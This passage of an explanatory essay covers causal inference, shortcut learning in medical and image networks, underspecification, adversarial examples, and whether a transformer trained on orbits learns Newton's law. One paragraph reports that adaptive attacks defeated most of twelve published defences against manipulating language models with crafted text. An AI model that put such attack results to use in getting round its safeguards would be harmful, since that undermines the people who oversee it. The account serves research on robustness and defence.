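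2. Comparing people on the same diet removes the influence of the unrecorded factor on the link between sodium and blood pressure. Averaged over the two diets, high blood pressure would affect 75% of people if everybody had a high sodium intake and 37.5% if everybody had a low one.
3. A quarter of 75% plus three quarters of 37.5% is about 47%.

Every network that fits the data and is consistent with this diagram gives the same 47%. Xia and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. They train two networks to fit the data while remaining consistent with the diagram, one to make the effect as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. If both networks give the same effect, the assumptions and the data together determine it.

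The test cannot show whether the diagram is right, because systems A and B have different diagrams that fit the same data perfectly. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sums this up as "no causes in, no causes out".

### The pneumonia case again

The pneumonia project, whose networks were not used in the clinic because of a pattern involving asthma, shows how easily a good answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to another. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the project's dataset of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals in 23 American states. A company had gathered the records mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were.

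The team trained eight kinds of model and had each one pick out the patients most likely to survive. When a model picked about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those it picked died, compared with 11% of patients overall. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other whether they picked 10% or 60% of the patients. The neural network had about 600 weights, and its accuracy hardly improved after the first 3,000 or so training patients, so more records of this kind would have done little to improve prediction.

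However, all of these patients had been in hospital, and the decision was about treating people at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They would have preferred data from patients randomly assigned to home or hospital, but ruled out such a trial as unethical.

The assumption fails for asthmatics because intensive care protected them in hospital. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account of the project, the doctors suggested this as a probable explanation when the team asked them about the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Another possible reason is that people with asthma often seek help sooner (Caruana, 2017).

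In a causal diagram, one arrow would run directly from asthma to death, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Another path would run from asthma through intensive care to death, and it would lower the risk. In these hospitals the protective path was stronger. Having asthma may even have made people less likely to die there, if asthma was what got them the better care, so the pattern may be causal. It would still be a mistake to use the pattern to predict what happens when their care is changed, because that intervention deletes the equation that sends asthmatics to intensive care. The networks estimated the risk of death given asthma and the usual treatment, but the hospital needed the risk of death given asthma and do(treatment at home).

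The rule is therefore harmless both for the records' original purpose and for an insurer's forecasts, because the number of deaths to expect at a hospital depends on the care asthmatics normally get there. Once hospitals use the prediction to decide who receives that care, the rule becomes dangerous and inaccurate, since more asthmatics die when they stay at home.

Even if the data had recorded each patient's treatment, the network's predictions might have made intensive care appear to increase the risk of death, because doctors give it to the patients who look sickest, partly based on signs that never reach the database. Statistical adjustment also could not have shown how these patients would fare at home, because none of them had been treated there.

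Caruana and colleagues returned to the dataset in 2015 with a model that adds up a separate, readable curve for each feature, plus a few curves for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It found the asthma pattern again, and it also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Because they could read the model, they could see which patterns to ask doctors about. They suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained the new patterns too, but they wanted further investigation before anyone changed the model. They also warned against reading the curves as causes, because adding or removing a feature and retraining would alter some of the other curves.

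### Experiments and stated assumptions

When a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, nothing else that affects the outcome can have influenced who got it, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the treatment. In System B, a researcher who set X at random would soon find that Y was 1 about half the time, whatever the value of X.

Cooper and colleagues suggested an experiment that would have been easier to justify than sending patients home at random. Randomly chosen doctors would see the model's predictions when deciding where to treat patients, and the other doctors would not. If the first group's patients did at least as well and more of them stayed at home, this would be evidence for using the model. The experiment would test the intervention the hospital was considering, but it would not reveal the effect of asthma.

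Without an experiment, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain, a causal conclusion needs assumptions that an analysis of correlations can do without. A common one is that the data include every confounder, meaning every common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Researchers can then compare treated and untreated people who are alike in those respects. If z stands for the recorded characteristics, the formula is:

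P(Y | do(x)) = Σ P(Y | x, z) P(z), where the sum runs over all values of z.

In words, you predict the outcome under the treatment for each type of person, then average the predictions, weighted by how common each type is in the whole population. A neural network can make these predictions, and Xia and colleagues describe the practical performance of such methods as impressive. The network's accuracy matters to the causal conclusion here, because poor predictions would make the average wrong. But the assumption is still needed to interpret the average as an effect. In System B nobody has recorded U, so even the most accurate network possible would give 0.9 when the true answer is 0.5.

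An estimate of a treatment's effect is harder to check than a forecast. Each patient either gets the treatment or does not, so the held-out data never contain both outcomes for one person. A model can therefore have a low prediction error and still give a bad estimate of the difference between the two outcomes.

Some newer networks estimate causal effects without being given a diagram, but they rely on assumptions built into the simulations used to train them. In *Do-PFN*, Robertson and colleagues (2025) trained a network on many simulated causal systems, including the results of interventions on them, so that it could estimate effects in a new dataset from observations alone. Given the data from the two coins, an ideal network of this type could only weigh 0.9 against 0.5 according to how often systems like A and B occurred in its training. That may be a sensible guess, but it depends on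 how well the simulated systems represent the real ones.

### Looking for what stays the same

Researchers can also learn about causes from changes that nobody planned as experiments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, use data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years. If the data include all the direct causes of an outcome Y, and the environments do not alter how these causes produce it, then the relation between the causes and Y should be the same in every environment. Relations that merely reflect one environment may change.

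Their method tests each possible set of predictors and keeps those whose relation to Y appears stable. It reports only the variables that belong to every set it keeps. If the assumptions hold, a researcher can limit the chance of naming any false cause to, say, 5%. Because the method is this strict, it often identifies no causes at all.

The two-coin example shows how this method can work and how it can fail. Suppose that in a second environment something disturbs X, so that in System B it matches the hidden coin U only 70% of the time. The chance that Y is 1 when X is 1 then falls from 0.9 to 0.66, and the method correctly does not identify X as a cause. Suppose instead that the hidden coin is biased in the second environment and lands on 1 in 80% of tosses. X still equals U, so the relation between X and Y doesn't change, although Y is 1 more often. The method would then wrongly identify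 X as a cause of Y, because the environment affected Y through the unrecorded coin.

Arjovsky and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They train a network to represent its inputs so that the same final classifier works best in every training environment. In their best-known experiment, networks learned to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. The digits were coloured, and in training the colour predicted the label better than the shape did. The test reversed the relation between colour and label. An ordinary network got 17% of the test images right, while a network trained by the new method got 67%, not far below the 75% possible from shape alone.

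Later work was less encouraging. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) proved that even in a simple linear setting the method can fail unless there are more training environments than misleading features. They also showed that for nonlinear relations it can fail badly when the test data differ enough from the training data, which is when people most need it. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped propose the method, compared it with others on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of them. These results don't refute the principle behind invariance, but a network trained to find invariant relations may not find them, and the relations it does find need not be causal.

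### Language models and reported experiments

Large language models are an interesting objection to this argument. They learn only from observation, by predicting the next word in a text. But people write about what they have done as well as what they have seen, and the training text includes reports of drug trials, repair manuals and arguments about what went wrong. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models learn how scientists write about causes, and that this wording matches real causal structure because the scientists understand that structure.

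This is a good argument, and it is consistent with the theorem. If a model's training text includes a report that somebody set X by hand and Y did not change, the model can answer correctly about System B. Its knowledge then comes from somebody else's experiment, as most people's knowledge of medicine does. Accurate next-word prediction shows how well the model has learned what people write, including their mistakes, but it does not independently confirm that what they write is true.

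*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) separates different causal tasks, which helps show what language models can do. A model may have to identify a causal relation that a passage states or implies, predict what will follow from a cause, or reason about what would have happened in other circumstances.

*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some favourable evidence for the harder tasks. It used diagrams that philosophers draw to test theories of causation, in which imaginary neurons make each other fire or prevent each other from firing. In a small test, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave excellent answers to questions about interventions on these diagrams, though not all its answers were correct. The prompts described in detail which neuron affected which, so the model had to reason from a causal structure but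 not discover one. The abstract format makes it harder for a model to rely on published discussions, as it could with familiar real-life versions of the puzzles.

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models it tested mostly retrieved causal knowledge from their training and did little new causal reasoning. They scored markedly lower on questions based on texts too recent for most of their training data than on older sets of questions. Reliance on memory would explain the gap, but the new questions may also have been harder. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

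The theorem would still apply to a better model, because it concerns the information in the data rather than skill in reasoning. Given only the four percentages from the two coins, neither a perfect language model nor a human statistician could tell System A from System B. Both would have to ask where the numbers came from, or set X and observe Y.

Language models can increasingly choose experiments. Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a system trained only on records of others' experiments can learn how to experiment, and can use that skill to discover causal links that were absent from its training. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* uses a language model to propose which variable to intervene on next. There is also a theorem that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned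 a causal model. When a model chooses an experiment, what it learned in training helps it decide which one to try, and the result is the evidence about the cause.

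## Why high test accuracy can fail under new conditions

People who only want a forecast can often ignore causes, as the insurers in the pneumonia example could. But a network's forecasts may still fail at a new hospital or on a new set of photographs. Testing on held-out data often doesn't reveal this weakness, because those data have the same peculiarities as the training data.

### Cows, camels and their backgrounds

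Suppose a network classifies photographs as cows or camels, and each animal appears in half of them. The animal's shape gives the right answer in only 90% of the photographs, because some animals are partly hidden. The background gives the right answer in 95%, because nearly all the cows are on grass and nearly all the camels are on sand. The held-out photographs come from the same collection, so both percentages are the same for them.

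A model that uses only the background is 95% accurate on the held-out test, and a model that uses only the animal's shape is 90% accurate, so anyone who chooses by test score will pick the background model. On new photographs of the animals against randomly chosen backgrounds, the background model's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing, while the shape model's stays at 90%.

Giving a model both cues does not solve the problem. If the cues' errors are independent, the cues disagree on 14% of the photographs. The background is right in 9.5% of all photographs and the shape in 4.5%, so the most accurate possible model follows the background whenever they disagree, which means it ignores the shape.

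A larger test would only measure the background model's 95% accuracy and the shape model's 90% more precisely. Sorting the test photographs by background would be more useful. About 500 of the 10,000 show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and the background model gets all of these wrong, while the shape model gets about 450 right. But researchers would have to suspect the background before they thought to sort by it, and if every cow were on grass and every camel on sand, the test would contain no such photographs.

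Here the background is a shortcut. The example resembles a well-known finding, cited by Nguyen (2026) in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, that image networks recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach.

In a popular story, an army trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network passed its tests but failed in use, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without were taken on sunny ones. The details vary between tellings and nobody has traced the story to a documented experiment, so it is best treated as a legend. Studies of chest X-rays provide much better evidence of this problem.

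### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new patients from both places and on patients from a group of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% at both NIH and the Indiana hospitals.

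A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two sources combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each training source separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The difference arises because the AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three quarters of such pairs from the combined data, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other comes from the NIH. A network can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a trivial model that ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital and still reached an AUC of 0.861.

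A network trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital from most regions of an image on their own. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

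This evidence doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so the team ran an experiment. They assembled several sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUC on held-out patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
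|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The rise in the middle column is strong evidence because the researchers created the difference between the hospitals, and the score rose with it. The fall in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the margins of error for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

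Some of the accuracy lost between hospitals may come from differences in labeling rather than shortcuts. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the others used. Patients also change over time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original set and 0.67 on a second set that extended almost a year later.

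### Detecting COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, many researchers announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. In such a dataset, any difference between the two sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly, and the held-out data contain no exceptions.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt networks that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. The positive images were 408 X-rays collected mainly from figures in scientific publications, and the negative images came from the NIH. The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

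The team considered other explanations for the loss of accuracy. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network was not the cause. The Spanish hospitals had diagnosed patients by laboratory test, so some positive patients may have had normal-looking lungs, but the gap remained when the team counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

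DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out which features affected the network's predictions. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without it and fell by a factor of almost 300 for the patient with it. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of those swaps had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19-positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

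The networks may have used some real signs of disease in the lungs, but the team concluded that these explained only a minority of their performance. Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing a network's design made little difference, while better data made a large one. The networks probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the university's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

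Testing a network at another hospital is much better than running another held-out test on data from the same source. But passing does not show that the network is safe, because the test detects only shortcuts that fail at the second hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the angle of an X-ray and a patient's sex at new hospitals too. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a network can gain accuracy in both by recognising men.

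Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, are a clearer example. Many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a patient who already has a drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested networks on two large public collections and found lower performance when it excluded images with drains. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so a network that relies on them to identify collapsed lungs could test well at many hospitals. But as Zech and colleagues point out, it could miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

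### Texture and shape

Photographs of everyday objects raise the same problem, although here the cue is part of the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects mainly by shape, as people do. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. To separate shape from texture, the team created 1,280 pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin.

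The team showed the pictures to people and four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose it 22% of the time, and the other three networks between 17% and 43%.

The networks' reliance on texture makes sense because neither their training nor the test required them to recognize objects by shape, as people do. A network that could only combine evidence from patches nine pixels wide, too small to show an animal's outline, still had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

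Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained ResNet-50 on the results. The new network chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than the standard network under almost every kind of distortion the team tried, except blurring. But its top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs was 83%, compared with 93% for the standard network, so the usual test alone would have favored the standard network.

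Training a network on both kinds of picture, and then a little more on ordinary photographs, avoided this loss of accuracy. Its top prediction was correct for 76.7% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. The reliance on texture therefore came from the training pictures, not from a fixed limitation of the network's design.

### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

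In the example of cows and camels, the network relies on the shortcut because it is more accurate on the test. The same happens with ink marks on photographs of skin. Dermatologists draw around spots they suspect are cancerous, sometimes using information that isn't in the picture, so the most accurate network for those photographs has to use the ink. Researchers who retrained the network on the same photographs should expect the same fault.

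*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Some of these models may be what the user wants, but the user cannot identify them from the test score, so which one the user gets is more or less random.

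A simple example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate β at which infected people infect others, and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both pairs of values fit the early data equally well. Yet about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and less than 5% in the second. Epidemiologists deal with this by measuring D in patients instead of inferring it from case numbers.

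Large networks have millions of unknowns instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The 50 networks had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The team then ran stress tests, each designed to check a particular kind of behaviour. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's rank on the ordinary test poorly predicted its rank on the pixelated photographs.

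The spread was smaller on some other tests. The standard deviation was 0.3 points for photographs with altered brightness and 0.2 points for ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and places. But networks with similar scores can give different answers. On average, a pair of the 50 networks disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

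Other fields produced similar results:

- **Eye disease.** Ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights did about equally well on photographs of the retina from familiar cameras. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data.
- **Genetics.** The team built 1,000 models that predict pressure in the eye from genes, each using different members of groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The models did about equally well on British people. The correlation between a model's performance on them and its performance on people of other backgrounds was only 0.135.
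- **Language.** One hundred versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, judged how similar two sentences were. Their accuracy was nearly the same, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

The evidence about skin disease was weaker. The accuracy of ten networks seemed to vary more for some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the variation for most of those types.

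These experiments probably underestimate the problem, because changing the random seed produces only a few of the networks that would fit the data. But when a good model and a bad one have the same test score, developers can choose the good one without losing accuracy, as long as they know which stress test to use.

Leo Breiman described the same situation in 2001, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same events. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors from a list of 30, and many of the resulting equations may fit the data almost equally well while suggesting that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

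Breiman was mainly concerned with what people infer from a model's contents. If 32 solutions predict equally well, the accuracy of one of them is poor evidence that its account of the data is right. D'Amour and colleagues add that which solution is chosen can affect the predictions when conditions change. The theorem about networks that fit the same data but disagree about interventions is an extreme case, because even unlimited data would not remove the disagreement.

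### When better test scores carry over

There is also good evidence that ordinary test accuracy is a useful guide to accuracy elsewhere. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every network did worse on these, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. However, the networks' ranking by accuracy barely changed, and a gain on the old test usually came with a slightly larger gain on the new one. If the best networks had been exploiting peculiarities of the old test, they should have lost their lead on the new one.

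In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many kinds of model on tasks such as identifying animals in images from cameras in new locations and classifying satellite images from later years. In most cases, they could predict a model's accuracy under the new conditions quite precisely from its ordinary test accuracy. Accuracy was usually lower under the new conditions, but the models with higher ordinary test accuracy usually still did better.

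The two findings seem to conflict because Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose ordinary accuracy was almost equal and so could predict little about how they would differ under new conditions. The results from D'Amour and colleagues show both patterns. They also tested a larger network that had first learned from a much bigger collection of photographs. It scored 86% on ImageNet and 52% on ObjectNet, compared with 76% and 26% for ResNet-50. The gap between the two networks was far larger than the differences among copies of either.

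The correlation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found that it was weak for slides of tissue from different hospitals and for some kinds of image distortion. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues found real datasets on which models with higher test accuracy did worse under new conditions. They suggested that earlier studies had missed this because they compared models trained in similar ways. The cow and camel models would fit this pattern, since the one with 95% accuracy falls to 50% while the other stays at 90%.

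In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) question whether the favourable results are relevant to shortcuts. They argue that many popular robustness tests change the conditions in ways that leave shortcuts useful, so a model that relies on them gains accuracy under both the old and the new conditions. This is a fair criticism of the tests as a way of detecting shortcuts. But many real changes also leave shortcuts useful, and for those the correlation between old and new accuracy is useful in practice. The network with the higher score is therefore usually the better choice, unless there is reason to think that the new conditions will make a particular cue unreliable.

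### Adversarial examples

The changes described so far happen by themselves, but people can also alter an input deliberately to make a network give a wrong answer. The alteration in such an input, called an adversarial example, is usually too slight for people to see. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and the network identified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

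Many researchers attributed such mistakes to flaws in the network, caused by too little data or by odd behaviour in regions that the training examples did not cover. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help to predict the label. A network learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can change them without a person noticing.

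Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, and altered it very slightly so that a trained network classified it as a cat.
2. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They did the same for a whole training set, with target labels chosen at random.
3. They trained a new network from scratch on this set, in which most of the labels look wrong to a person.
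4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

On a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the new network classified 63% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of its training pictures was unrelated to their labels, so it must have learned from the faint alterations. The alterations therefore contained information that was also useful for recognizing real cats.

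Preetum Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples are simply errors. He altered images in ways that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed that every adversarial example exploits a useful pattern, so the two results are compatible. Together they show that accurate networks can depend on real but fragile patterns, and that they also make mistakes that correspond to no real pattern.

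If a network recognises cats by a faint pattern in photographs, its accuracy on unaltered photographs is real. But somebody who assumes that it relies on ears and whiskers will be wrong about when it will fail.

### Larger networks and broader data

Most of the networks in these experiments are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. By 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, could classify 72% of ObjectNet photographs correctly, compared with 33% for an ordinary ResNet, although both got about 76% right on ImageNet.

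Broader data should help. If more than about 11% of the cow and camel photographs have random backgrounds, the background is right less than 90% of the time, and the shape becomes the better cue. Ordinary training will then favour the shape, even if nobody identifies the shortcut or uses a special method to find stable relations.

Training on broader data only helps with conditions that the data include. Networks like CLIP do well on drawings and paintings of objects, but they are trained on images from the internet, which has many drawings and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) reports that networks trained only on natural photographs did much worse on these images. The paper concludes that much of the apparent ability to handle new conditions came from having already seen examples of those conditions.

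A network trained on images of snow, sketches and beaches will be more reliable on all of them, and the reason may not matter to a user. It matters when somebody uses the good results to predict how the network will perform on images that are rare on the internet, such as those from a new kind of medical scanner.

The preference for texture has also weakened but not disappeared. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), Gavrikov and colleagues tested models that accept both images and text. These models chose shape over texture more often than the older networks had. Changing only the wording of the question could move one model's preference for shape from 49% to 72%, compared with about 96% for people.

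Large models can also find shortcuts in the tests meant to measure them. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu and colleagues gave leading models, including GPT-5, medical questions that came with images. The models often answered correctly even after the team removed the image, and sometimes changed their answers after trivial changes to the question. Answering without the image is sometimes legitimate, because a patient's symptoms may be enough for a diagnosis. But a high score on questions that can be answered this way is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

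Scale has done less to prevent deliberate attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models with specially written text. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers had reported very low success rates. The designers had tested their defences against known attacks, while Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence.

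Nguyen still counts shortcuts and adversarial examples among the unsolved problems of 2026. He also points out that there is no generally reliable way to tell whether an input lies outside the conditions a network was trained for. Researchers knew what ImageNet contained, but when a model is trained on much of the internet, they often cannot tell whether a test presents new conditions or repeats something in its training data.

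## Does learning to predict lead a network to the underlying laws?

Nobody knows all the rules that produce photographs or medical records, so it is hard to tell whether a network trained on them has learned those rules. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating a small world whose laws they know. They train a network to predict what happens in that world, then check whether it has learned the laws or something else.

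The best-known experiment of this kind is about planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His finding made the planets' positions very predictable but did not explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to much else. The law is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that matches Kepler's accuracy in predicting orbits also learns Newton's law.

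### A network trained on orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a token, like a word in a text. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next token.

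The network's predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future path depends on the state of the system, which consists of the masses of the planet and the sun, their relative position and their relative velocity. The network received only positions, so it would have to infer the masses and the relative velocity.

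### The inductive bias probe

Someone who knows Newton's laws can learn a lot from a few measurements, because the laws rule out most ways of extending them. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested their network by giving it a few examples of a new quantity and looking at how it extended them. They call the test an inductive bias probe, and for the orbits it works as follows:

1. Choose a random formula that turns the true state of a planet into a single number.
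2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples, each consisting of an orbit and the number that the formula gives for it.
3. Have the copy predict the number for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 different formulas, using a fresh copy each time.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.
6. Take many pairs of orbits and check whether the copies give similar answers for the pairs that the oracle treats as similar.

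Many formulas fit 100 examples, so the last step does not grade answers as right or wrong. It checks whether two orbits in nearly the same state get nearly the same answer, as they should under any formula if the network extrapolates from the state. The orbit network failed this test, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

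### Five wrong laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet had a length of 1. For a planet on a nearly circular orbit, the correct force is then close to an arrow of constant length that points at the sun. The network's predictions were still poor, although an oracle that knew the state and copied from the two most similar examples did well.

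They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using about 10,000 simulated systems, and had a program search for a short formula that matched its predictions. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. The same program recovered the correct law all five times when run on the oracle's predictions.

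Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a new law for each sample. That conclusion may be too strong, because all five samples came from a single fine-tuned network. If no short formula describes the network's predictions well, a search for one may return a different formula each time. A safer conclusion is that the network's force predictions follow no simple law.

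Part of the task was unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the network could hardly have inferred that mass from positions, because a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network the true force at two points on each test orbit, which leaves only the distance to account for. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. Its force predictions gave the formula F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong, so the missing masses don't explain the whole failure.

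Three leading language models of 2025 also did badly on a small version of the task. Vafa and colleagues gave them a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that those ten values were forces. The models could almost certainly have reproduced Newton's law if asked, so they probably had trouble identifying where it applied.

### Walking along a line and playing Othello

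Tests in two simpler worlds gave similar results. In one, a walker steps left, steps right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. In the other, two players place discs on the 64 squares of an Othello board. The state is the walker's position or the arrangement of the discs, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same state. A network that extrapolates from the state should give the same answer for sequences that lead to the same state, and usually different answers when the states differ.

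Vafa and colleagues scored networks on treating equal positions alike and on telling different positions apart, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative model. On the line with five positions, every network they trained always chose a legal move. An older type of network called an LSTM scored 0.78 on the first measure and 0.92 on the second, but the transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68. Scores were high for two positions and fell as the line got longer.

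The Othello transformer chose a legal move 99.9% of the time and scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. A transformer with random starting weights, never trained on Othello, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves did not make the network more likely to extrapolate from the board.

However, the same training helped a great deal when Vafa and colleagues taught the transformers new tasks that depend on the board:

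| New task | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy after training on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

So the network had learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Across the five kinds of network, those with better probe scores also tended to do better on these tasks, but five is a small sample for inferring a correlation.

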